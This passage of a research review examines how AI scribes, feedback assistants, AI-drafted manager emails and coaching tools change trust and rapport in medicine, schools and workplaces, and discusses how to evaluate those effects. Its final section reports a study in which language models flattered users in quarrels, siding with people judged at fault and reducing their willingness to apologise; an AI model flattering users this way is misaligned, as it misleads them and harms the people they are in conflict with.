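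Patients felt safer asking CLEAR basic questions than asking a clinician, so CLEAR and scribes may have opposite effects on what patients say. But Gong and colleagues warn that CLEAR can keep a sensitive disclosure and pass it on to clinicians the patient did not have in mind. A patient might ask CLEAR what "benign" means but avoid mentioning an old addiction. The CLEAR studies reported no comparison group.

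### Attention, rapport and trust

The strongest evidence is about attention. The Singapore study found more eye contact with a scribe, and patients' ratings of listening were higher in the emergency departments and almost unchanged in Hawaii. At Emory, ratings of the clinician's attention showed no detectable difference. The average effect on how much attention patients feel they get is most likely a small improvement or none. A large average loss looks unlikely when clinicians can choose when to use the scribe. These studies cannot show what would happen if a hospital required the scribe at every visit, including visits where doctors now turn it off.

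The evidence on rapport is mostly doctors' accounts and the simulation in Dubai. Doctors describe more small talk and quicker reactions to a patient's mood, which would improve both warmth and coordination. They also describe awkward requests for consent and remarks addressed to the microphone. None of the scribe studies in this section gave real patients a rapport questionnaire in visits both with and without a scribe. It is reasonable to expect a modest benefit for patients who don't mind the recording, but nobody has shown it.

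The evidence on trust is the weakest. The emergency department study measured whether patients would recommend the clinician, which is related to trust but also depends on much else about the visit. In the experiments with written replies, people trusted AI's wording more but trusted replies less when they were labeled as a chatbot's. However, those experiments involved strangers and imagined illnesses.

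Patients who withhold information may still trust their doctors. In the fracture clinic, patients rated their trust in their doctor to use the scribe properly at an average of 3.67 out of 5, and their trust in the health system to protect their data at 3.35. A patient who doubts only the health system could give her doctor the highest score on the Wake Forest scale and still not mention her drinking. To detect this, an evaluator needs to ask her separately about the doctor, the recording and what she left out.

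## What studies of teachers and students have found

AI feedback assistants write to students in the teacher's name, unlike medical scribes, which write about the patient. Students also ask chatbots questions they might have asked a teacher, and some software coaches teachers on how they talk to students. Experiments fairly often find that labeling feedback as AI-generated makes it feel less caring. There is much less evidence on how AI changes students' views of their own teacher.

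### Feedback and grades from a teacher who uses AI

In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) had one researcher play two tutors, one labeled human and the other AI, to keep the feedback the same and change only the label. Twenty-seven computer science students, who believed the labels, explained what short pieces of code do in two text-chat sessions of about half an hour each. The table shows their median scores.

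| | Maximum | "Human" tutor | "AI" tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness (such as feeling that the tutor cares) | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Support for the student's own choices | 36 | 29 | 27 |
| Feeling competent | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Enjoyment | 12 | 11 | 10 |

The gap in relatedness was the largest relative to its scale, but it was not statistically significant after correcting for four comparisons (p = 0.038; threshold 0.0125). The interviews also suggested a gap, as 11 students questioned whether an AI could offer real care or connection, although 13 said the two tutors' feedback felt similar. The human label led some students to work harder but made others worry about making mistakes or asking too many questions.

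For the first ten students, the researcher knew which tutor they were playing and could have been warmer when playing the human. After that, the researcher did not know, and checks of the chat logs found no clear change in behaviour. The larger limitation is that students rated someone they had just met. Vu and colleagues dropped a question about closeness because students would not become close to a tutor in one session.

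Studies differ on whether labeling feedback as AI-generated lowers trust in its provider. Vu and colleagues cite experiments by Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus in which people found the provider more trustworthy, especially in expertise, when the label said AI. Abendschein and colleagues found that people rated a grader lower on competence, trustworthiness and goodwill when it was labeled as AI. In an older study by Lipnevich and Smith, some students discounted praise from a "computer" because they assumed it praised everyone. A student might likewise discount a teacher's "Great insight!" after seeing the same comment on a friend's essay.

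Some teachers may prefer to send AI feedback as their own. Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, tested a similar situation with 148 adults following an online programming tutorial. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the feedback. Fifty participants were told it came from a human teaching assistant and received it after a minute. Another 49 also waited a minute but knew it came from AI.

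The 27 of the 50 who believed in the assistant or were unsure spent an average of 948 seconds on each module, compared with 741 seconds among those who knew about the AI. The other 23, who did not believe in the assistant, spent less time than the people who knew about the AI, wrote simpler programs and were more likely to say they had skimmed the feedback.

The researchers did not choose who believed the label, so disbelief may not have caused the poor work; people who were already bored might also have been more sceptical. A fairer test compares everyone who saw the human label with everyone in the delayed AI group. Morris and Maes report that believers' time on the task was 0.61 standard deviations above the AI group's and disbelievers' was 0.70 below it. Weighting these by the shares who believed (54%) and disbelieved (46%) gives 0.54 × 0.61 − 0.46 × 0.70, which is almost zero, so the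 false label does not seem to have increased average effort. Students may find their own teacher's name more believable than an unseen assistant's, but they would also have more reason to feel deceived.

Participants rated the feedback as about equally helpful whatever they believed, so a survey about helpfulness would have missed these differences. Such surveys are common. In the pilot *Artificial intelligence-assisted feedback in pharmacology education*, students rated faculty-reviewed AI feedback on how clear, useful and easy to act on it was, and on how it affected their confidence. The median was 4 out of 5 on each, and nobody gave less than 3. These ratings don't measure what the students thought of the teachers who sent the feedback.

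*As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*, a randomised experiment, measured students' motivation as well as the quality of their essays. Students who received AI feedback improved their essays as much as those who received a teacher's, within a margin of 0.35 standard deviations either way. But the teacher's feedback left students with more intrinsic motivation (interest in the task for its own sake), a difference that essay quality alone would not have shown. Differences in how connected students felt to the source of the feedback statistically accounted for this gap, but this is only a correlation because the experiment did not randomly assign feelings of connection. The two kinds of feedback also differed in wording, so the gap could reflect both what the feedback said and how students reacted to its source.

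Surveys suggest that many students are wary of teachers who use AI. In *To Use or Not to Use*, Gao, Zhang and Chen (2026) surveyed 156 university students. Of these, 37% supported AI use by neither students nor faculty, and 31% supported use by both. The students' concerns about faculty use were mainly about teaching quality. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), some students accepted an AI grader for practice but wanted a person to check real grades. Staff on their course already checked automated exam grades, which may have shaped that view.

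*From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026) repeated a survey in higher education between 2024 and 2026. Students' opinion of teaching materials made with AI got worse even as AI became more familiar, and they consistently wanted to know when instructors used these materials.

Teachers interviewed for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) expected students to discount feedback with an AI label, and the study recommends that teachers state what they checked and changed. By contrast, one teacher in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) pasted AI feedback into a chatbot and asked for "one paragraph in teacher voice". The rewritten feedback may be easier for students to understand, but it is also harder for them to tell how much of it is the teacher's.

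### Students who ask AI instead of the teacher

The most widely quoted figure on AI and student–teacher relationships comes from an online survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports that half of the students surveyed agreed that using AI in class "makes me feel as though I am less connected to ...". The survey ran from June to August 2025 and covered 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12, roughly ages 14 to 18. It used quotas and weighting to make the sample nationally representative.

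The researchers also grouped students by how many uses of AI they reported in their classes.

| Uses of AI in class | Students | Feel less connected to the teacher | Would rather work with AI than a teacher when confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 338 | 46% | 25% |
| 2–3 | 355 | 48% | 38% |
| 4–6 | 337 | 56% | 52% |

Students who reported the most uses of AI were 10 percentage points more likely than those who reported the fewest to feel less connected. The 95% confidence interval, calculated without the weighting, is about 2.5 to 17.5 points, so the gap is probably real. But it doesn't show that AI made students feel less connected. Schools with large classes may both buy more AI and leave students feeling neglected, and students who already feel distant from their teachers may notice AI more.

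The statement is also leading, because it assumes a cause ("makes me feel") and was not paired with one about feeling more connected. Even among those who reported one use of AI or none, 46% agreed, so many were probably giving an opinion about AI in general rather than describing their own experience. The Center for Democracy & Technology's press release *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools* nevertheless says that AI use in the classroom "is also having negative effects on students".

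Laird and colleagues surveyed 806 teachers, and 55% agreed that AI gives teachers more time to interact directly with students. This account is more positive than the students' account, but both could be right if teachers spend the extra time with only a few students. To test whether AI changes how connected students feel to their teacher, an evaluator could introduce it at randomly chosen schools first, then ask students at all the schools how connected they feel, without mentioning AI.

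Interviews show more clearly how displacement happens. In 2024, Hou, Man and colleagues interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American universities for *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025). Thirteen described AI coming between students who asked each other for help. One student never used AI, but her friends answered her questions with code from ChatGPT. Another said that people who admitted they were struggling were now told to just ask ChatGPT. A third missed the camaraderie of being stuck on an assignment with a friend, but no longer thought asking friends for help was worth the effort.

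The title's claim that AI is "eroding" student communities is stronger than 17 interviews can support. The students compared the present with their memories, and computing students probably took up AI earlier than most. The study is also mainly about classmates, and a student who stops asking friends for help may still see the teacher just as often.

More recent surveys suggest that most students don't turn to AI first. In Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), 26% of American teenagers said they first ask a teacher or parent when stuck on schoolwork, and 14% ask a friend. About one in ten start with an AI tool, although *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), also from Common Sense Media, reports that 70% use AI for schoolwork. These figures have no earlier baseline and combine teachers with parents, so they cannot show whether fewer students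 now ask teachers for help.

Students who use AI for feedback can still trust their teachers more. Student Voice's *Students use Generative AI for feedback, but trust teachers more* summarises a survey by Michael Henderson and colleagues at four Australian universities. Of 3,328 students who had used AI for feedback and compared the two sources, 90.5% found teachers' feedback trustworthy, compared with 60.1% for AI feedback. Some students may ask AI because it is available at midnight or because they would be embarrassed to ask a person. If they would never have asked a teacher the same question, using AI has not reduced their contact with teachers.

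Teachers can miss gaps in students' understanding even when students still trust them. *An AI Policy Isn't a Playbook* (Tench, Weinstein and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of more than 1,000 American public school teachers and principals and interviews with 12 educators and 31 young people. One 16-year-old said, "I don't usually go to my teachers. I kind of just go to Chat." Tench told ABC News (*New report looks at how AI is impacting trust*, 2026) that teachers therefore miss the questions that would normally reveal those gaps.

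The suspicion effect works in both directions between teachers and students, because students write with AI too. Brookings' *Trust and learning in the age of AI* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that AI had made more than half of American public school teachers in grades 6 to 12 more distrustful of whether students' work was their own. Tench and colleagues call the result "two-way suspicion" and report that some students deliberately write worse to avoid an accusation. When a teacher wrongly suspects a student, the student unfairly loses the teacher's trust, even if neither of them used AI. An evaluator who asks only students about teachers would miss teachers' distrust of students.

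### AI that coaches the teacher or tutor

Tutor CoPilot is an assistant that suggests replies for tutors to send during live text chats with schoolchildren. The tutor picks a strategy and can edit the suggestion before sending it. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which the system improved students' learning and tutors more often used strategies that promote deeper learning. The system cost about $20 per tutor a year.

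These results cover what students learned and how tutors taught, but not whether students felt closer to their tutors. A good hint from Tutor CoPilot might make a tutor seem more attentive. But students may also be reading words that the software wrote, and they could feel misled if they found out. A trial of its effect on relationships would need to vary what students know about the tool, as well as whether tutors have it.

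Other systems leave the conversation to the teacher and report on it. Dorottya Demszky and colleagues ran several randomised trials of this kind, in which software measured how much instructors talked and how often they built on what a student had said, known as uptake. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026) summarises the main effects on talk:

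| Who received the feedback | Effect |
|---|---|
| Mentors | 5% less talking by the mentor, 10% more uptake |
| Instructors in a large online course | 13% more uptake |
| Tutors, or tutors and students, who saw a live meter of who was talking | Students' share of the talk rose by 13–14% |

The last row describes Talk Meter. If its effect is a relative increase, a student who had produced 30% of the talk would produce about 34%. When students could also see the meter, the increase included more mathematical reasoning.

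The 2026 study found that automated feedback led student tutors to use more of the recommended talk moves and learners to reason more, but it did not change the balance of talk between them. Tutors may therefore improve what they say without giving learners a larger share of the conversation.

Uptake, or building on a student's idea, is a more direct form of observed attention than eye contact because the tutor has to follow the idea first. But none of these figures measures trust, rapport or whether students feel attended to. A tutor who repeats a student's words to raise a score may sound mechanical. Adding a question such as "Did your tutor try to understand your idea?" to the next trial would take little effort and would show whether students notice the difference. Coaching is the use of AI most likely to help the relationship, but the evidence for it is still based on how people talk.

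### What is special about schools

Unlike a doctor's patients, a teacher's students talk to each other about the feedback they get. If each of 28 students has an independent 5% chance of realising that AI wrote their feedback, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^28, or about 76%, and that student may tell the rest of the class. Evaluators should therefore randomise teachers or whole classes instead of individual students, and allow for clustering in the analysis. A teacher also divides limited time among many students, so the average can hide which students gain from any time saved.

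Teachers also grade the students who rate them, so a student may rate a teacher highly out of fear or poorly because of a low mark. If the assistant changes marks as well as comments, ratings may change for reasons that have little to do with attention. Someone other than the teacher should collect the answers before final grades come out and promise not to show them to the teacher. The evaluator should record earlier marks but not adjust the main result for marks the assistant may have influenced, because that could remove part of the effect under study.

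Children need questions that suit their age. Younger ones tend to choose the ends of a scale, may be confused by reversed statements, and may say what they think an adult wants to hear. An 8-year-old and a 15-year-old may also mean different things by a four on a five-point scale. The evaluator should try the questions out aloud with a few children of the right age and compare only groups of similar ages. The Student-Teacher Relationship Scale does not solve this problem, because teachers rather than children fill it in.

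Finally, most relationships between students and teachers start over each year. Students have little basis for trusting a new teacher in September and know far more by December, so ratings may rise or fall in every class over those months whatever software the teacher uses.

### Following a feedback assistant through one term

Suppose a group of schools wants to know whether an assistant that drafts comments on essays harms 14-year-olds' relationships with their English teachers. The main question asks students how much they agree, from 1 to 5, that "my teacher pays attention to my work". The schools decide in advance to accept a fall of no more than 0.2 points in the average score, which is how far it would fall if one student in five moved down one step.

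With a standard deviation of 1 point and 90% power, the formula used earlier for the scribe gives 526 independent answers per group. If 20 students in each class answer and the intraclass correlation is 0.10, the design effect is 2.9. Each group then needs about 1,525 answers, or 77 teachers with one class each. A single school with four teachers in each group would have a margin of error of at least half a point, so it would have to join other schools.

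| Week | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | All teachers write their own feedback |
| 3 | All students answer the baseline survey |
| 4 | The evaluator randomly chooses which teachers get the assistant, trains them and tells their students how they will use it |
| 5–14 | Teachers use the assistant or continue as before; five students per class answer a short survey each week |
| 15 | All students answer the final survey, before final grades |

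The baseline survey takes place in week 3 because students can't say much about a teacher they have just met, and before the random draw so that the result can't affect anyone's answers. The weekly survey is adapted from the system described in *A Large-Scale Observational Study on Obtaining Lightweight, Randomized Weekly Student Feedback* (2026), which surveys a different random sample of students each week. In a class of 25, surveying five students a week for ten weeks would mean two short surveys per student. The weekly responses would show whether ratings dipped when the assistant was introduced and then recovered.

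The weekly survey could also change the teaching. In that study, university courses with fewer than 250 students gained about 0.05 points on learning-related ratings each additional time they used the system, perhaps because instructors acted on the answers. To avoid this, the evaluator should withhold the weekly answers from all teachers until the term ends.

As with the doctor's drafted replies, the evaluator should record whether teachers opened each essay, how much of each draft they changed, and how many students asked them about the feedback. The final survey should ask students who they think wrote the comments, but only after the questions about the teacher.

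Suppose these are the average ratings:

| | Week 3 | Week 15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 3.6 | 3.9 | +0.3 |
| With the assistant | 3.6 | 3.7 | +0.1 |

The assistant has probably done some harm. Its estimated effect on students' ratings of how attended to they feel is −0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.32 to −0.08, so the schools cannot rule out a fall larger than they said they would accept. A school that gave every teacher the assistant would have no comparison group. It would see ratings rise by 0.1 and might conclude that the assistant had helped, although they would have risen more without it.

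The schools' next step depends on the records. If many teachers sent drafts without opening the essays, students had good reason to feel ignored, and the schools should deal with that before they change the label. If teachers read every essay and corrected the drafts carefully, but students believed nobody had, a clearer description of the process might help. The schools could test the new description the next term with a new random draw.

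Researchers should also question the same students the following autumn, a few weeks after they meet their new teachers. If the students who received AI-drafted feedback are slower than the others to believe that a new teacher reads their essays, the damage has lasted beyond their relationship with the previous teacher.

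## What studies of managers and employees have found

Employees, like students, depend on the person who writes to them, because a manager can affect their pay, workload and job security. In experiments, people usually think less of a manager or colleague after learning that AI did much of the work. Most of these experiments used imagined bosses, strangers or a single task, so they are weak evidence about how employees see their own manager after months of AI-drafted messages.

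### Emails from the boss

Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman tested how 1,158 full-time workers in the United States reacted to an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. All participants spent at least half of their working hours at a computer. Each read one of eight randomly assigned scenarios, in which the sender was either the participant or a supervisor, and the AI's part ranged from light editing to writing most of the email from a short prompt (Dolan, 2025, *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*).

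The table shows how participants judged supervisors. The authorship figures come from Dolan, and the others from the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*

| Participants who agreed that | Low AI assistance | High AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor was the author | 93% | 25% |
| The supervisor was sincere | 83% | 40–52% |
| The email was professional | 95% | 69–73% |

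Participants saw the supervisor's prompt in some scenarios but not in others, which probably explains the ranges. The 25% is for a scenario without the prompt. With about 145 people per scenario, the margin of error for a difference between two scenarios is roughly 10 points, so chance cannot explain a fall of at least 31 points in perceived sincerity. But participants rated the heavily assisted emails as no less effective, and most were comfortable with a supervisor using AI in this way. Asking only about effectiveness or comfort would have missed the fall in perceived sincerity.

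Participants judged their own use of AI about the same at every level of assistance, but judged supervisors more harshly as the AI did more. In USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*, Cardon suggests that people assume they would reread their own email until it sounded like them, but imagine that a boss wouldn't make that effort. Managers who ask themselves whether an AI-written email would offend anyone are therefore likely to underestimate the reaction.

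The researchers highlighted the passages that AI had written or edited, so the study shows how employees react when they know AI was used. It could not test whether employees can detect AI text themselves. The University of Florida writes that they often can, but Cardon notes that participants in earlier research struggled to do so. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), whose scenarios include feedback on a marketing project, concludes that people form overly positive impressions of senders even though AI is widely used. Many employees may therefore think well of a boss who sends AI-written praise until they learn that AI wrote it.

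### Condolences and scheduling notes

AI can save a manager effort in writing both a scheduling note and a condolence message, but the effort is part of the message only in the condolence. A note that moves a meeting to Thursday only has to give the right day and room. A condolence message contains almost no information, and a grieving employee values it largely because her manager stopped to think about her.

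Research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett supports this distinction. They found that people criticised the use of AI much less for practical tasks, such as organising schedules or writing code, than for social ones, according to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*. Everett attributes this to the impression that someone who uses AI for a social task cares less about it and has made less effort. Cardon and Coman's participants also thought AI more suitable for reminders than for praise, but the experiment included only the congratulatory email.

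An evaluator should sort messages by type before averaging their ratings. Suppose a manager uses AI to draft 95 practical notes and 5 personal messages to an employee. If knowing about the AI doesn't change the employee's ratings of the notes but lowers her rating of each personal message by 1 point, her average rating falls by only 0.05 points. She may still base her opinion of the manager mostly on the five personal messages.

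Some companies may let software speak for the manager. Participants in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) accepted an AI "clone" of a manager as a supplement to human contact but resisted it as a substitute. They trusted the clone more if they already trusted the manager, and some said they often couldn't tell whether the manager or the clone had written a message. Employees may use AI too. In *‘It’s just his AI and my AI going back and forth’*, Munis (2026) reports that a woman asked her AI tool to interpret a message she suspected her boss's AI had written. The tool then offered her a draft reply. The story comes second-hand from an executive whose company sells AI coaching tools, but it shows why an evaluator should record AI use by both people.

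### Performance feedback

The best field experiment on AI feedback at work predates ChatGPT. In *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied 265 employees of a financial services company who phoned customers about overdue loans. Every day for a month, either an AI system or one of six managers reviewed five of each employee's calls, marked the mistakes and suggested better wording. The company randomly varied whether the AI or a manager produced the feedback and, separately, which of them it named as the source. The table shows the average amount each employee collected per day, in local currency.

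| | Company named a manager as the source | Company named AI as the source |
|---|---|---|
| A manager produced the feedback | 10,489 | 9,994 |
| AI produced the feedback | 11,882 | 11,212 |

On average, AI feedback raised collections by 12.9%, and naming AI as the source lowered them by 5.4%. If a company told employees the truth about the source, collections would be 11,212 with AI feedback and 10,489 with a manager's, a gain of 6.9%. If it passed off AI feedback as a manager's, the gain would be 13.3%. A truthful company would therefore give up about half of the gain, but a company could keep all of it only by lying to employees about who is judging their work.

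The AI feedback was more thorough. It pointed out about 24 mistakes per email, compared with 11 in the managers' feedback. Employees seem to have noticed, because in a survey after the experiment, those who received AI feedback trusted its quality more. This increase was about six times as large as the drop in trust from naming AI as the source. Tong and colleagues treat the drop as bias, since the AI feedback was better. But none of the employees had received feedback from an AI system before, so some caution was reasonable. Naming AI as the source also made employees more afraid of losing their jobs to it. The company was not using AI to replace them, but they had no way to check the company's intentions.

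None of this measures a relationship with a manager. The feedback emails named only "a manager in the quality control department", and the managers in the experiment had no say over promotion or dismissal. On average, the employees were about 20 years old and had worked there for three months. The harm from telling employees that feedback came from AI was clear only among those with up to three months' service, so Tong and colleagues suggested human feedback for newcomers and AI feedback for veterans. A difference of a few months is a weak basis for that advice, and a significant result in one group but not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ.

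Newer experiments suggest that AI evaluation changes how people work and what ratings they get. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) found that people produced more when they knew AI would judge their work, but the quality was lower for a given quantity. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), participants made tools in the video game Minecraft. Human managers rated 46% of the tools as advanced, while two AI managers each rated 1% as advanced. The AI managers also paid less. Employees may resent a low rating whoever gives it, so evaluators should check whether an assistant makes a manager's ratings stricter before they blame its writing for harming the relationship.

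There is less evidence on managers who draft annual reviews with AI. Cardon reports that employees judge AI more harshly in performance reviews than in routine messages. *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback* compares criticism from AI with criticism from a leader and measures shame, self-confidence and withdrawal from work. In that comparison the AI replaces the manager, whereas most drafting tools leave the manager in charge. A more useful trial would randomly assign managers to write reviews alone or to correct an AI draft, then measure whether employees think their manager understands their work.

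### Coaching for difficult conversations

AI can also coach a manager before a conversation without writing what the manager says. Managers interviewed for *How Managers Perceive AI-Assisted Conversational Training for Workplace Communication* (2025) saw role-play with AI as a way to practise, particularly if they could tailor the scenario and get feedback on repeated attempts. The study did not include the views of their employees, who would be the ones to notice whether the conversations improved.

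*Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) compared two AI coaches with a plain handbook for people preparing to negotiate at work. Participants found the handbook more usable and more empowering than either coach. One coach, Trucey, reduced fear slightly more than the other, a generic AI coach (by 0.23 standard deviations). These outcomes, too, describe only the person who was coached. Someone who feels less afraid may listen better, or may press harder and leave the other person feeling bullied. Researchers would have to ask the other person to find out which happened.

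### Workslop

Workslop is AI-generated work that looks finished but is of little use to the colleague who receives it. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports that researchers from Stanford University and BetterUp, a leadership coaching platform, coined the term in the *Harvard Business Review*. They surveyed American desk workers in September 2025, and 40% believed they had received workslop in the past month. Most of it passed between peers, while 16% went from leaders to their teams.

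The survey asked recipients how the work had changed their view of the colleague. They could choose "less", "the same" or "more" for five qualities, including trustworthiness. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*, 42% of recipients saw the colleague as less trustworthy, about half saw them as less capable and reliable, and nearly a third were less willing to work with them again. The 42% of recipients is about 17% of everyone surveyed (0.40 × 0.42).

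These answers don't show that AI itself damages trust. Recipients had to guess that AI had produced the work, and anyone who reported workslop had by definition judged it to be poor. They had to recall what they had thought of the colleague beforehand, and bad work is easier to remember than good work. The survey also had no comparison with poor work written without AI. If, for example, trust fell by 12 points after a careless memo written by a person and by 15 after the same memo with an AI label, the label would account for only 3 of the 15 points.

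BetterUp also sells coaching and offers it as a remedy on the same page, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The page gives the sample as 1,004 in one place and 1,150 in another. The research paper, *Workslop*, reports similar results from 962 participants: 38% had received workslop and 52.7% admitted sending some. People who felt less safe speaking up at work were more likely to send it, so poor relationships could lead to workslop as well as result from it.

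For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534 about what makes a good colleague, human or AI. The researchers compiled the answers into an "AI work etiquette", a set of obligations for preparing, sharing and taking responsibility for AI-supported work. Someone who sends an AI draft without reading it leaves the checking to the recipient, who then has good reason to trust the sender less. An evaluator can measure this extra work by asking recipients how long they spent correcting documents written with AI and documents written without it.

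### How colleagues judge people who use AI

Unlike the workslop survey, experiments can keep the quality of the work constant. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, had 1,026 engineers review identical code. Those who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, so an average across all employees would understate the harm to them.

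Evaluators in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) scored profiles that showed each worker's accuracy and how often the worker had relied on AI. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised the score by about 1 point, and each extra percentage point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36. If two workers were both 80% accurate, the one who relied on AI for 60% of answers would score 18 points lower (50 × 0.36) than the one who relied on it for 10%. Some penalty may be fair if the score is meant to reflect personal skill, because correct answers taken from AI are weaker evidence of that skill, but a penalty is harder to justify if the employer only wants correct answers.

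*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, which found that people who use AI at work both expect and receive lower ratings of competence and motivation. In a hiring task described on the researchers' poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), people who did not use AI themselves hired AI users less often. Schilke and Reimann also found that people have less trust in those who disclose using AI.

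AI use can also affect how people treat the user. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were willing to give up some of their own resources to punish AI users. In *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour*, Wu and Jiao (2026) surveyed 375 employees twice and found that those who thought a colleague worked more with AI gave that colleague less help. These employees tended to see the colleague as lazy or as avoiding responsibility. Because people who already dislike a colleague may be quicker to notice the AI use, Wu and Jiao also ran an experiment with imagined colleagues. Participants in that experiment only said whether they would help, which is easier than actually helping.

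These penalties may shrink as AI becomes standard. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that using AI will then reveal less about a person, and that colleagues also react to what the person achieves with it. An evaluator should therefore compare how colleagues react to good and poor AI-assisted work, as well as measuring how they react to AI use itself.

### What power does to the answers

Employees may inflate their ratings on a questionnaire such as LMX-7 because they worry that their manager will guess who gave a low one. If all employees inflate their ratings by the same amount, the comparison between teams with and without an assistant still works. It fails if the assistant makes employees more cautious. Suppose trust is really 70 out of 100 without the assistant and 64 with it. Employees without it add 4 points, while those with it add 10 because they suspect that software will read their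 answers. Both groups then report 74, so the 6-point difference doesn't show up in the ratings.

Managers often control the rollout of an AI assistant and can bias the results, for example by giving it first to a team that already gets on well or by scheduling the survey just after bonuses. Someone outside the management line should assign teams at random and fix the survey dates in advance. Randomising whole teams reduces the effective sample size, because answers from the same team tend to be similar. With six answers per team and an intraclass correlation of 0.20, 360 answers give only as much information as 180 independent ones.

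Asking people whether they use AI is unreliable. In a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, 61% of those using AI had avoided revealing it (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025, *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*). *The Fabricated Front* (2026), an analysis of 1,250 interviews with professionals, argues that disclosure rules can produce formal compliance while the concealment continues. Message logs would show who used the assistant, but they could also reveal to a manager who had complained to whom. Employees who learn that the company keeps such logs may trust it less, so the evaluation could itself cause the harm it was meant to detect.

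In Choudhuri and colleagues' study, an employer surveyed its own staff with some protections. Participation was voluntary, a review board approved the study, and the researchers removed identifying details from the data. But the survey asked about co-workers in general. Questions about one's own manager need stronger safeguards, because job title and length of service can identify someone in a team of six even without a name. The table estimates what four safeguards would cost a company with 60 managers and six employees under each.

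| Safeguard | Cost in precision |
|---|---|
| The company sees no results for teams with fewer than five answers | If 70% of employees answer, about 58% of teams get no result of their own |
| Outside researchers collect answers without linking one survey to the next | Measuring change takes 2.5 times as many people, if a person's two scores correlate at 0.6 |
| Employees add random answers to a sensitive question | The survey needs nearly six times as many people, if the true share of "yes" is 20% |
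| Only volunteers share their message records | If a quarter volunteer, the margin of error doubles |

The minimum group size doesn't affect the main comparison if outside researchers hold the individual answers, because they can still include every team when they compare teams with and without the assistant. But it protects people less than it seems to. If a company learns that ten employees averaged 4.0 and that the nine full-time ones averaged 4.2, it can subtract 9 × 4.2 from 10 × 4.0 and work out that the only part-timer gave about 2. The researchers should therefore check each new table against those they have already released.

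Randomizing some responses hides each employee's true answer even from the researchers. Each employee privately tosses a coin before answering "Do you trust your manager less than six months ago?" They answer truthfully if it lands heads, and otherwise let a second toss decide between "yes" and "no". If 35% say "yes", about 25 percentage points come from the second toss. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of all employees trust their manager less. A single "yes" doesn't prove that the employee who gave it does, but the added randomness makes the method impractical for a small company.

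For most companies, a better compromise is for outside researchers to link each employee's answers across surveys with a code that the employer never sees. This makes change much easier to measure than with unlinked surveys. Employees still have to trust the researchers, and some will refuse. If a fifth refuse, the margin of error grows by about 12%. The problem is worse if those who refuse trust their manager least, because a larger sample would not correct that bias.

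## Detecting one-sided advice and lost contact

Employees who trust the researchers can tell them what they think of their manager's messages, but an assistant can also affect the relationship without changing any message. A manager may ask it how to handle a difficult employee, who never learns what it advised. Or the manager may ask it something the employee used to explain. Logs of messages between the two don't record the advice, and they show the lost conversation only as an absence of messages, so an evaluator has to look for both effects deliberately.

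### Flattering advice about a quarrel

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to agree with users or flatter them more than the facts justify. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

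The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants chatted live with an AI for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how ratings differed between flattering and disapproving replies.

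| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real quarrel, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effect on repair was about a third as large for real quarrels as for the imagined ones in the first experiment, perhaps because people know much more about their own conflicts. It is still noticeable for a single chat. Crediting the reply to a person or to an AI made no significant difference to either rating, so labeling the source of the advice would probably not protect the other party.

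Willingness to apologise is only an intention, so the researchers also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person, which are closer to something that person would notice. In this exploratory analysis, 50% apologised or admitted fault after flattering advice, compared with 75% after disapproving advice.

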